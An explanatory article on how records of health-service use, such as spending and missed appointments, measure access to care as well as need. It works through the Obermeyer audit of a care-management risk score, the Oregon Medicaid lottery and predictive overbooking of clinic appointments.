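# When records of service use measure access instead of need: deployed cases and how to detect the fault beforehand

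## Why service use is not the same as need

A health system that ranks patients by last year's spending to find those who need extra care will rank a sick person who could not get to a doctor below a healthier person who could. Hospitals, school districts, county agencies and aid programmes all face the same difficulty. They have to decide who gets help but cannot observe how much help each person needs, so they use their records of what each person has used.

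*Need* here means how much a person would benefit from the help on offer. *Access* means everything besides need that decides whether the person gets a service, including money, insurance, distance, time off work, language, trust, and whether there is a provider nearby. A *proxy* is a recorded quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe, as spending does for need. An *access-confounded proxy* also depends on access, so two people with equal need but different access leave unequal records. *Unmet need* is need that leaves no record because the person got no service.

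In machine learning, the *target* is the quantity a decision should depend on, and the *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict instead. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* calls these the "ideal target" and the "actual target". *Label bias* is a systematic gap between label and target that differs between groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists barriers to health care as one cause, since a person who sees no doctor gets no diagnosis.

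Defining need as benefit is stricter than everyday usage. In the notation of *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), Y(1) is a person's outcome with help and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Need in the strict sense is the expected difference, Y(1) − Y(0), whereas most risk scores estimate only how badly things will go without help. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that scored unemployment claimants by how long they would probably stay on benefits and sent the high scorers to compulsory job services. Predicted duration turned out to be largely unrelated to how much the services helped. Liu and colleagues accept that there can still be good moral reasons to put the worst-off first. In practice, most evidence about need is evidence about illness or hardship. But even a perfect measure of illness would only approximate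 need, and spending is a less direct measure still.

### Two causes and one record

A *causal diagram* uses arrows to show which quantities influence which. Here, one arrow runs from need to recorded use and another from access to recorded use. The model has data only on recorded use, and the decision follows from the model's score.

The National Academies' *Health-Care Utilization as a Proxy in Disability Determination* (2018) separates the same two causes. The US Social Security Administration had asked a committee whether health-care use could indicate how severe an applicant's impairment is. The committee listed factors that affect use independently of need, including whether local providers accept the person's insurance, how easily the person can get an appointment, copayments, transport, language and, for disabled people, access to ramps, lifts and sign-language interpreters. It reviewed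 more than 60,000 titles and abstracts and about 700 studies, and found no evidence that use alone can predict disability or disease severity. This finding is limited because hardly anyone had studied the question. For a few conditions, including chronic kidney disease, the committee did find some evidence that more visits and hospital stays go with more severe disease, but the models behind that evidence also included factors besides use.

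Need and access are also related. People on low incomes have higher rates of heart disease, stroke and diabetes, and they more often delay care or go without it because of the cost. The errors in the record therefore fall most heavily on people whose need is high, so they do not average out.

Poor access can lower some counts of service use and raise others. The National Academies committee noted that patients who face language barriers receive fewer preventive services but have higher rates of hospitalisation. Correcting a record for access therefore requires knowing how that kind of record is produced.

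### A worked example

Suppose that each unit of need calls for $1,000 of care, and that people in group A receive 90% of the care they need while people in group B receive 60%. Then

spending = $1,000 × need × share of needed care received

A person in A with spending of $4,500 has a need of 5, because 5 × $1,000 × 0.9 = $4,500. A person in B with the same spending has a need of 7.5. If a programme admits everyone at or above $4,500, a person in B has to be 50% sicker than a person in A to get in. This gap is the same at any cut-off, since the ratio is always 0.9 to 0.6. At the $4,500 cut-off, the programme excludes people in B with a need of at least 5 but less than 7.5, while admitting people in A with the same need.

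Now give the programme a perfect model, one whose score equals each person's spending to the dollar. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed values, overall or within a group, and this model is calibrated in both groups. Write E[use | score, group] for the average use among people who share a score and a group. Then

E[use | score, A] = E[use | score, B]

E[need | score, A] ≠ E[need | score, B]

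At a score of $4,500 both averages in the first line are $4,500, while those in the second are 5 and 7.5.

Predicting spending more accurately does not help, and it can do harm. If the groups are equally large and equally sick, a cruder model whose only input is each person's need makes its best prediction at $750 per unit of need, halfway between $900 and $600. This model ranks people exactly by need, but it fails a calibration check against spending because people in A spend 20% more than it predicts and people in B spend 20% less. An analyst who chose between the two models by how well they predict spending in each group would reject the one that ranks people correctly.

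Deployed systems can also pass such checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a care-management algorithm that predicted costs accurately for every group, although Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. More generally, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) shows that an algorithm can meet criteria of fairness between groups and still predict the wrong quantity. The perfect spending model violates the standard in Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) that patients with the same score should have the same true need, whatever their race.

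Checking that standard requires a *second measure*, a measure of need obtained in a different way from the label, such as a blood test or a household survey. Spending data alone is not enough, since $4,500 fits a need of 5 with 90% access as well as it fits a need of 7.5 with 60% access. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical decision systems before deployment, requires that the second measure be independent of the label and its inputs, that a clinician could defend it as a measure of need, and that it come from outside the data the model uses. It warns against using another record of service use that is affected by the same barriers to access. If the programme in the example checked spending against the number of visits, the two would agree because the same 90% and 60% access rates would affect both.

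### What the Oregon lottery found

All of this assumes that access changes use while need stays the same. Ordinary records are a poor test of that assumption because insured and uninsured people already differ in health, so a clean test requires access to be assigned at random. When Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2012) compared the two groups without random assignment in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, insurance appeared to make people's health worse, which suggests that sicker people are more likely to take it up.

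Oregon did that in 2008, when it held a lottery for places in part of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The state had closed that part to new adult applicants in 2004 and now had money for about 10,000 more. In five weeks 89,824 people joined a waiting list, and the state drew 35,169 of them by lottery and let them apply. Only about 30% of those drawn enrolled, because many never returned the application and about half of those who did were ineligible, mostly because of their income. Finkelstein and colleagues removed people who could not have qualified, and some other entries, then compared 29,834 winners with 45,088 people who were not drawn.

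Because the draw was random, winners and others had the same need on average at the start. Winning raised the chance of having insurance by about 25 percentage points. To estimate the effect of coverage, the analysts took the difference in use between all winners and all others and divided it by the difference in coverage, which multiplied it by about four.

| First-year outcome | People not drawn | Effect of winning | Effect of coverage |
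|---|---|---|---|
| Any hospital admission | 6.7% | +0.5 points | +2.1 points (about 30%) |
| Any outpatient visit in six months | 57.4% | +6.2 points | +21 points (about 35%) |
| Yearly spending | $3,156 | +$226 | +$778 (about 25%) |

The spending figure is the least certain of these. Finkelstein and colleagues estimated it from survey answers by assigning each kind of use an average cost, and its margin of error runs from about $50 to about $1,500. The survey had an effective response rate of 50%. The admissions data come from hospital records, not the survey. An initial burst of postponed care probably does not explain the results, because the survey asked about recent use about 13 months after coverage began, and an earlier survey found no larger effect.

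Coverage affected some records more than others. Most of the extra admissions did not come through the emergency room, which fits the idea that people who cannot pay can put off planned care more easily than emergency care. But emergency records can also depend on access. The first-year survey showed no clear change in emergency visits, but *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use* (Taubman et al., 2014) found that coverage raised them by 0.41 per person, or 40%, over about 18 months.

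About two years after the lottery, Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013), in *The Oregon Experiment*, interviewed 12,229 people around Portland, took blood samples and screened for depression. This gave them a measure of health separate from diagnoses. Coverage raised the share of people who reported a new diabetes diagnosis by 3.8 percentage points, from a base of 1.1%, with no significant change in blood sugar. Positive screens for depression fell by 9.2 points, from 30%, while new depression diagnoses rose by 3.8 points, from 4.8%, an increase that was only just statistically significant. Judged by diagnoses alone, coverage would have appeared to make people depressed.

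Baicker and colleagues estimated that insurance raised yearly spending by $1,172, or about 35%. If spending is proportional to need, as in the worked example, a gap of 25% to 35% means that an uninsured person must be 25% to 35% needier than an insured one to reach the same cut-off. That is less than the invented 50%, but it is the effect of insurance alone, among poor adults who had signed up for a lottery. Distance, language and time off work can add to the gap.

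Some of the extra care that insured people receive may do no good, in which case their records overstate need and the records of uninsured people may be about right. The Oregon data allow for this possibility, since Baicker and colleagues found no significant improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which randomly assigned American families to insurance plans between 1974 and 1982, also found that more generous coverage increased spending. According to Finkelstein and colleagues, spending was 45% higher under full insurance than under the least generous plan. *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance* describes deductibles as reducing needed and unneeded care alike. This changes little for ranking people, because equal need has produced unequal records whether the insured record is too high or the uninsured one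 too low.

### Label, input and funding rule

A decision system can use service records as a proxy for need in the outcome a model is trained to predict, in the model's inputs, or as the basis for dividing money, and the remedy depends on which.

Liu and colleagues caution against attributing the use of spending as a label, discussed above, to naivety. Much health care data exists because insurers need bills, and cost is what institutions have available. The same thing happens outside medicine. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose label is the use of homelessness services, and acknowledges that the label misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas and never use a shelter. Collecting more of the same data will not fix such a label, because every new record has the same fault.

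Errors from service use are easier to correct when it is an input than when it is the label. Suppose the label is a sound measure of need and the only input is past spending. If the two groups are equally common at $4,500, the model will predict a need of 6.25 at that level, which is 1.25 too high for A and 1.25 too low for B. With an added input that tracks access, the model can learn from the label that $4,500 means a need of 5 in A and 7.5 in B. Without a sound label, the data can't correct the error. Inputs that reflect access are easy to overlook. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026), a study of language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, assembled 32 variables that should not directly affect the urgency rating, from a starting list that included insurance status and how the patient arrived.

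A funding rule can confuse use with need even without a model. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people with an average need of 5, but one has group A's access to care and the other has group B's. Past spending is $4.5 million in the first district and $3 million in the second. A government that divides $7.5 million in proportion to past spending gives 60% to the first and 40% to the second, though their needs are identical. Rules about individuals can work the same way. For conditions in six body systems, Social Security's list of disabling impairments includes a criterion of three hospital stays within 12 months, at least 30 days apart and each at least 48 hours long. An applicant who cannot get into hospital cannot meet this criterion, however ill, and has to qualify by another route, such as the later step that weighs age, education and work experience.

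It also matters whether a person reviews the score before the decision is made. Liu and colleagues write the automatic version as a threshold rule, in which everyone whose score exceeds t gets help and t often comes from the budget. They note that in practice, decisions usually combine the score with someone's judgement. In the causal diagram, that judgement adds an arrow from need to the decision that bypasses the records. A nurse who meets a patient from group B with a need of 7 and spending of $4,200 can see how ill the patient is and recommend them for help. Software that applies the $4,500 cut-off directly will reject every such patient.

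The nurse is an imperfect safeguard. She meets only the people who turn up, and someone with no record may reach neither her nor the software. Staff may also disregard a score for reasons unrelated to need. Liu and colleagues mention a trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's recommendations about job programmes. Still, when staff repeatedly overrule a score for the same sort of patient, the overrides are evidence that the score is wrong, and a fully automatic system produces no such evidence.

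## Health spending used to choose patients for extra care

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and closer coordination of their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software that scores all their patients to identify who should get one first. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one such score. Industry estimates at the time suggested that tools of this type scored roughly 200 million Americans a year. In a 2023 interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said the maker's own figure for this product alone was 70 million.

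The hospital system in the audit ran the software three times a year. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for enrolment. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the hospital system sent the primary care doctor information from the patient's records and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling. Nobody considered patients below the 55th percentile, so the score alone excluded more than half of all patients.

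The software was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims. The data included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Two assumptions connected spending to need. Health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, and developers assumed that the patients with the highest spending would be the sickest. The audit accepts the first assumption and tests the second.

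### The audit

Obermeyer and colleagues studied all primary care patients enrolled in risk-based contracts at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Under these contracts, the provider shares the financial risk of high costs. The study mainly compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified only as white. All the patients had insurance, about 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. Lack of insurance, the barrier that the Oregon lottery removed, therefore cannot explain what the audit found.

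The team ran the check a developer would run, comparing actual spending on Black and white patients with the same score. At the median score, later spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The team considered these differences of 3% and 4% small enough to call the score well calibrated on cost.

Comparing patients by illness instead of cost gave a different result. At the 97th percentile of the score, where the programme selected people automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had 26% more. Black patients were sicker at every level of the score. The true gap may be wider, because the count includes only diagnosed conditions.

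Laboratory results and blood pressure readings are a better second measure, although they exist only for patients who came in for the test. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the team calculated that gaps of this size imply mortality differences of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. The team also ran several tests to check whether the programme had improved the health of the people it admitted, which would make comparisons by score less reliable, and ruled out a large effect.

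As in the worked example, equally sick people in the two groups cost different amounts. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients, or about 24% of the average white patient's $7,540. The gap was $1,144 when the team held the specific conditions constant, so part of the larger figure reflects which illnesses people had.

Black patients had lower spending than white patients on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. Even with no adjustment for illness, they made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94) and more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). One would expect this pattern if planned care was harder for them to get and they reached a hospital only once a condition had become urgent.

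The audit cannot show how much each barrier contributed. Obermeyer and colleagues list transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, discrimination by doctors, and lower trust in the health system. Their best evidence on the doctor-patient relationship is a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care that guidelines recommend.

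### How the simulation reaches 46.5%

The audit's best-known figure comes from a simulation of how the illness gap affects who gets a place on the programme. The simulation starts with everyone above the cut-off and repeatedly replaces a healthier white patient with a sicker Black patient from below it. For example, a Black patient with seven chronic conditions would replace a white patient with two. The swapping stops when the next two patients are equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raises the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

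The 46.5% figure does not estimate the share that a better score would produce. The simulation uses the illnesses that patients turned out to have during the year, which nobody knows when choosing them. It also swaps in one direction only, so very sick white patients below the cut-off never get in and fairly healthy Black patients above it never lose their places. The Black share is therefore probably higher than it would be if the programme simply ranked everyone by illness.

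The figure also depends on how one does the exercise. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides by the audit's senior author, Mullainathan, describes the same replacement procedure and reports a rise from 17.7% to 36.1%. The slides give an illness gap of 28% where the paper has 26%, so the measurements must have differed somewhat too. The Black share at least doubles in both versions, but the exact size of the increase is less certain than the illness gap, which the team observed directly.

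### Three labels, trained the same way

An experiment that Obermeyer and colleagues ran on the same data is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the remaining third, again leaving race out. The models differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (defined as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each model, the team took the patients at or above the 97th percentile and calculated their share of all costs, avoidable costs and active conditions.

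| Label | Total costs found | Avoidable costs found | Active chronic conditions found | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues stress how similar the models are otherwise, since no accuracy column varies by more than 4.4 percentage points while the share of selected patients who are Black nearly doubles. This slightly understates the differences in accuracy. In relative terms, the conditions model captures 27% less of total spending than the cost model and 41% more of the illness, differences that matter to a buyer who cares more about one outcome than the other. But a developer who compared the models on overall accuracy would not have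 guessed from those columns how much the choice of label changed which patients were selected.

The avoidable-cost model selects more Black patients than the total-cost model, perhaps partly because poor access to care raises emergency spending. If so, the label still depends on access, but the error favours the people whom the total-cost model leaves out. The result might not hold in a hospital system where people with poor access also stay away from the emergency room.

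The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is also a more realistic measure of what a new label can do than the 46.5% figure, because these models used only information that a real score would have. The team published its code with a synthetic version of the data, and other researchers have since reanalysed that data with fewer inputs.

### The manufacturer's response

The team had no contact with the manufacturer until the analysis was complete. The company then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

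The two sides then tested a fix together. They changed only the label, from future cost to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell from 48,772 conditions to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of that improvement was built into the test, because the new label takes account of chronic conditions and the excess is also measured by counting them. A test against laboratory results would have been more independent. The 84% also comes from a test on existing data. Obermeyer and colleagues describe an unpaid collaboration that aimed to put a better label into a future version, but they report no results from patients selected by a health system using the new score.

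The paper does not name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators did on 25 October 2019, in a letter to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group. According to Government Technology, the letter called on the company to show that its Impact Pro software was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database says the regulators reasoned that a score based on past spending puts white patients first because they have had greater access to care.

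Optum, the UnitedHealth company that developed the software, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". In its statement, included in another report in the AI Incident Database, the company described the cost model as one of many elements in choosing patients, the most important being "the doctor's expertise".

In the audit, 1.3% of patients enrolled in the programme, and 19.2% of those were Black. If the programme had chosen patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's actual enrolment rate, the Black share would have been 18.3%. If it had chosen the patients in each band with the most predicted chronic conditions, the share would have been 26.9%. Human judgement therefore closed about a tenth of the gap between choosing at random and choosing by predicted illness. The doctors were not solely responsible for this, since enrolment also depended on matters such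 as which practice a patient attended and whether their insurance had been continuous. Still, Optum's safeguard was in place at this hospital and corrected very little. It could not help patients below the 55th percentile, because their doctors never received a prompt.

### Why nobody had caught it

When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. An algorithm trained to predict cost should do well on that test.

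Simple comparisons between groups would have been just as reassuring. A *subgroup audit* compares a system's scores, errors or decisions between groups of people, and the simplest version checks whether one group scores lower or gets fewer places. Here the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of the score and the average white patient at the 50th. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. Black patients' care also cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540. Someone who saw only these numbers might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients, but Black patients should have been further ahead than they were, because they had 1.9 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 1.2.

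To see this, an auditor needs data that are rarely kept in one place. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and the claims that went into them, and they knew that the label was total cost. They also had each patient's later spending, self-reported race, and full medical records with diagnoses and test results. Outside researchers usually have to study commercial algorithms without seeing how they work. A hospital that buys a score has its own medical records but may not know what the score was trained to predict, and an insurer may have bills without the laboratory results.

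On the podcast The Other 80, Obermeyer said that data is the biggest bottleneck and that the problem is even worse in hospitals with few resources.

Lack of data is only part of the explanation, though. Once asked, the manufacturer reproduced the central finding on 3.7 million patients, so it could obtain scores, race and chronic conditions for all of them. Comparing illness at equal scores is not difficult, but the company had apparently never had a reason to do it.

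In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer says that most of the health care organisations that came to him after the audit had no list of the algorithms they were using and nobody responsible for the results. They all told him it sounded like a lot of work when he advised them to make a list, check how well each algorithm did its intended job, both overall and for the groups they wanted to protect, and put one person in charge.

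Cost was also an easy measure for the developers to choose, because it is a single number already in the data, whereas illness is spread across blood pressure, kidney function, hospital stays, prescriptions and other records. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that cost is a very efficient summary of health needs and requires no cleaning. Cost is also a plausible measure, since sick people of any race cost more to treat than healthy people. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured label is distinct from the other kinds that researchers had described, and harder to detect.

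### If the programme exists to save money

A health system might accept all of this and still want to predict cost. Care management is supposed to pay for itself by keeping people out of hospital, and the patients with the largest future bills seem to offer the largest savings. On this view, the score worked as intended. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable, because at least part of the programme's goal is to reduce costs. UnitedHealth made a similar point in its public response, saying that the researchers had confirmed the model to be "highly predictive of cost".

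The weak point in this argument is that the programme may not be able to reduce a patient's high costs. If Y now stands for spending, the saving from a place on the programme is Y(0) − Y(1), the patient's costs without the extra help minus their costs with it. Total cost is close to an estimate of Y(0) alone. For example, a patient on long-term dialysis will have very high costs with or without a nurse to coordinate the treatment. According to an article in AJMC, a managed-care journal, hospital admissions in the United States cost $434 billion in 2017, and potentially preventable admissions of adults accounted for almost $34 billion of that, or about 8%.

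Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that care management mainly prevents sudden deteriorations that end in very expensive care, and that it raises spending on primary care and help at home. Their introduction is more optimistic, describing the programmes as widely thought to reduce costs. If the savings come from preventing emergencies, then avoidable cost is the natural label for a buyer who wants to save money.

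In the three-label experiment, a health system that wants to save money does better by predicting avoidable cost than total cost. The top group under the avoidable-cost label accounts for 21.5% of avoidable spending, against 18.7% under the total-cost label, a 15% increase in the money that the programme might save. The group is also 21.0% Black instead of 14.1%. When the model is trained on chronic conditions and ignores money, the top group still accounts for 18.2% of avoidable spending, so a health system that switched from predicting cost to predicting illness would give up very little of what it hoped to save.

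This does not prove that either alternative would save the most. The experiment counts all emergency and hospital spending as "avoidable", much of which no programme could prevent. To find out who benefits, a health system would have to assign places at random and compare the results, which the audit did not do. If such a trial showed that total cost identified the patients with the largest savings, the financial case for using it would be much stronger. The health system would then have to justify giving places to healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones to save money. That would be harder to defend in public, and New York's regulators had already signalled that they might treat it as discrimination.

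A model that predicts cost accurately is the right one for an insurer that wants to forecast next year's spending. The problem arises when someone uses that forecast to decide which patients get a nurse. This score's stated goal, however, was to predict complex health needs, and Obermeyer says that its makers marketed it, and its customers used it, to find people who were going to get sick.

### Later evidence, up to 2026

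The audit prompted some vendors and buyers to look at their own tools. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm that sells risk scores, used the audit's definition of racial bias to test its own models. The researchers offered to help organisations remove bias from their algorithms free of charge, according to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the audit. In 2019, eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined Scientific American's requests for comment.

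The broadest later evidence comes from private and government insurers that approached Obermeyer for help. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, he says that his team worked with insurers whose software resembled the one in the audit, and that all the algorithms that predicted cost were biased. He adds that the same repair worked in those settings, or that he would expect it to. This suggests that the fault came from using cost as the label, not from one company's product. But the interview is weaker evidence than the audit, because these insurers came forward when they were already worried and it gives no figures for the size of the gaps or the improvement.

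It is much harder to say whether care-management tools still predict total cost in 2026, because there appears to be no published survey of which labels current tools use, and no published audit that repeats the 2019 comparison on a current version of Impact Pro. In June 2026, Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress since the audit on a KFF podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026).

Health care companies still have financial reasons to predict cost. In another episode of the same series, KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*, Optum's chief executive Patrick Conway said that health care needs incentives aligned with "total cost of care, quality and experience". A company with those incentives has good reason to forecast spending, but it could do so without using the forecast to choose patients for extra care. A buyer can find out whether the forecast is used this way by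 asking the vendor what outcome the score predicts, and then comparing how sick patients from different groups are at the same score.

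## Missed appointments used to overbook clinics

The care-management score failed because it predicted cost instead of illness. Software that predicts missed appointments has the right target, because clinics want to know who will turn up and the label records who turned up in the past. A good model can therefore predict attendance accurately. Some clinics then cause harm by giving the slots with the longest waits to the patients who seem least likely to attend.

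Patients worldwide miss about 23% of appointments on average, according to Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues in *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows*. Each missed appointment, or no-show, can leave a doctor idle while other patients wait weeks for an appointment. Many clinics therefore overbook by giving two patients the same time.

*Predictive overbooking* uses software to choose which patients share a slot. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, describe its two parts. A model first estimates each patient's chance of attending, from records such as past absences, postcode, employment and the day of the week. An optimiser, a program that searches for the best arrangement, then fits the patients into slots so as to minimise

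schedule cost = w₁ × patients' waiting time + w₂ × doctor's idle time + w₃ × overtime

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ express how much the clinic cares about each item. The first term adds up everyone's waiting time, so an hour of waiting counts the same whether it is spread across all patients or falls entirely on one group.

### A morning with five patients

In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a clinic has four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00 and five patients, a to e. Patients c, d and e are the least likely to attend. The optimiser puts d and e in the same slot and c in the slot straight after it. If everyone turns up, the morning goes like this:

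| Patient | Booked for | Seen at | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9:00 | 9:00 | none |
| d | 9:30 | 9:30 | none |
| e | 9:30 | 10:00 | 30 minutes |
| c | 10:00 | 10:30 | 30 minutes |
| b | 10:30 | 11:00 | 30 minutes |

When all five patients attend, the doctor finishes half an hour late, and b waits as long as c and e. Suppose that a and b each have a 90% chance of attending and that c, d and e each have a 60% chance. All five then attend on about one morning in six. Patient c waits whenever d and e both attend (36% of the time), while b waits only if c, d and e all attend (22% of the time). Among patients who attend, c, d and e wait 9.6 minutes on average, and a and b wait 3.2.

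The arrangement is efficient. If a and b shared a slot, they would both turn up 81% of the time and someone would have to wait. Putting c after the shared slot also helps the clinic, because c has a 40% chance of being absent, which would let the doctor catch up. The optimiser can produce this schedule without any information about race. But in the example, c, d and e are Black and a and b are not, because Black patients in the United States miss more appointments on average.

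### The same clinic with different objectives

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) measured the effect using data from a large specialty clinic. The data covered about 40,000 appointments on the East Coast of the United States (Jercich, *Study*, Healthcare IT News). About 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% were Black (Healthcare Brew, 2023). With the standard method, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients. This figure seems to come from schedules the team computed from the clinic's data, not from waits measured at the clinic.

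The team then tried several changes. Shanklin and colleagues report the results, measuring the loss of efficiency against the standard method.

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 30% | none |
| Same attendance chance for every patient | none | 14% |
| Socio-economic inputs removed from the model | 10% | 4% |
| Objective: shorten the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
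| Objective: shorten the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | not statistically significant | 1% |

Removing inputs such as postcode, marital status and employment left a third of the gap in place, because a patient's record of past absences contains much of the same information. It also made the predictions worse, which made the schedule less efficient.

The last method keeps the accurate predictions and changes only the first term of the scheduling objective, so that it measures the waiting time of the group that would otherwise wait longest. Efficiency hardly fell. This suggests that many schedules are almost equally efficient, and that the standard objective did not favour the fairer ones.

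This method requires the clinic to use each patient's race when it books appointments. Shanklin and colleagues thought in 2022 that American rules were unlikely to forbid this for scheduling, but they expected some clinics to be reluctant. Equalising average waits across racial groups also doesn't specifically help a white patient who has no car and often misses the bus. The objective that protects the individuals with the longest expected waits would help that patient, but it left Black patients waiting 8% longer.

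### What an absence records

Missed appointments depend in large part on access, even though they can look like a patient's choice. *Personal, health system, and geosocial disparities in appointment nonadherence* found that, at family medicine clinics in Pennsylvania, the odds of a no-show were 64% higher for patients on Medicaid and 32% higher for uninsured patients than for those with commercial insurance. English speakers had 13% lower odds than other patients. These estimates are adjusted for other recorded factors.

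Patients are much less likely to miss an appointment when they don't have to travel. *Closing the gap*, a study of telehealth, found that remote appointments had 63% lower odds of a no-show than in-person ones. Black patients with a remote appointment were less likely to miss it than white patients who had to travel. Patients who take remote appointments may differ from those who don't, so the journey may not explain the whole drop. Among patients with remote appointments, the odds of a no-show were still 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and 70% higher for Hispanic patients.

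Some missed appointments are caused by the clinic. *Nudging New York*, a study of 11 community health facilities, found that the strongest predictor of a no-show was whether the patient had an assigned provider, followed by how far ahead the appointment was. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* reports a survey of 186 patients who had missed appointments, in which the most common reason was not knowing that they had one. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* that patients at an English hospital trust often told staff they had tried to cancel by phone or email without success. If such a cancellation never reaches the booking system, the patient will be recorded as a no-show.

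Overbooking based on these records can therefore penalise a patient twice for the same shortage. In *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*, Hathaway, Yanamala and colleagues (2025) built a no-show model for children's clinics in West Virginia and proposed rules for double booking. One rule would book a follow-up visit into the same slot as a new patient who had already waited more than three months, because long delays make absences more likely. A child who had waited months for an appointment could then have to wait again at the clinic.

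*Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*, a study from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, notes that long waits can also discourage patients from coming back. Suppose a patient has missed one of four appointments, a no-show rate of 25%. She attends the next one but is double-booked, waits an hour and loses pay. Her rate falls to 20%, but if she then misses two appointments, it rises to 43%. The software is now more likely to double-book her again, and the waits that result can help produce the absences it predicts.

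Shanklin and colleagues describe this kind of feedback loop but do not measure it. An earlier study at the Toronto hospital, *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging*, found that family income and the number of caregivers affected both no-shows and waits of more than an hour. The loop could explain this finding, but so could a simpler explanation in which hardship causes both.

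People who miss appointments often need care more than most. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) cites evidence that mortality rises with the number of primary care appointments a patient misses, to as much as three times the usual rate after adjustment for existing illness. Among patients with mental health conditions, the increase was more than eightfold. These deaths may result partly from missed care and partly from the problems that keep people away. Either way, a clinic that gives likely absentees its worst slots makes care less convenient for people at high risk.

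### One score, two uses

A clinic can respond to a high no-show score without double-booking. If a patient has a 40% chance of missing her appointment, the clinic can put someone else in her slot, or it can phone her and offer a lift. The prediction is the same and may be equally accurate in both cases, but only the offer of a lift is meant to make her more likely to attend.

The case for overbooking is that a clinic may be unable to do much about absences. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (Peng, 2023) describes a health centre for underserved patients in New Orleans where about a quarter of appointments went unused. The centre sent reminders, but its staff felt that they could not control patients' work schedules, transport or the weather. Better overbooking would at least let them treat more people each day. The overbooking software adds up the predicted absences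 in each hour, so four 15-minute appointments with a 25% chance of absence each make one expected no-show, and the clinic can book a fifth patient. The aim is reasonable, since an unused slot also deprives somebody of care, but it leaves open who should have to wait, because the extra patients are still booked into the hours with the most predicted absences.

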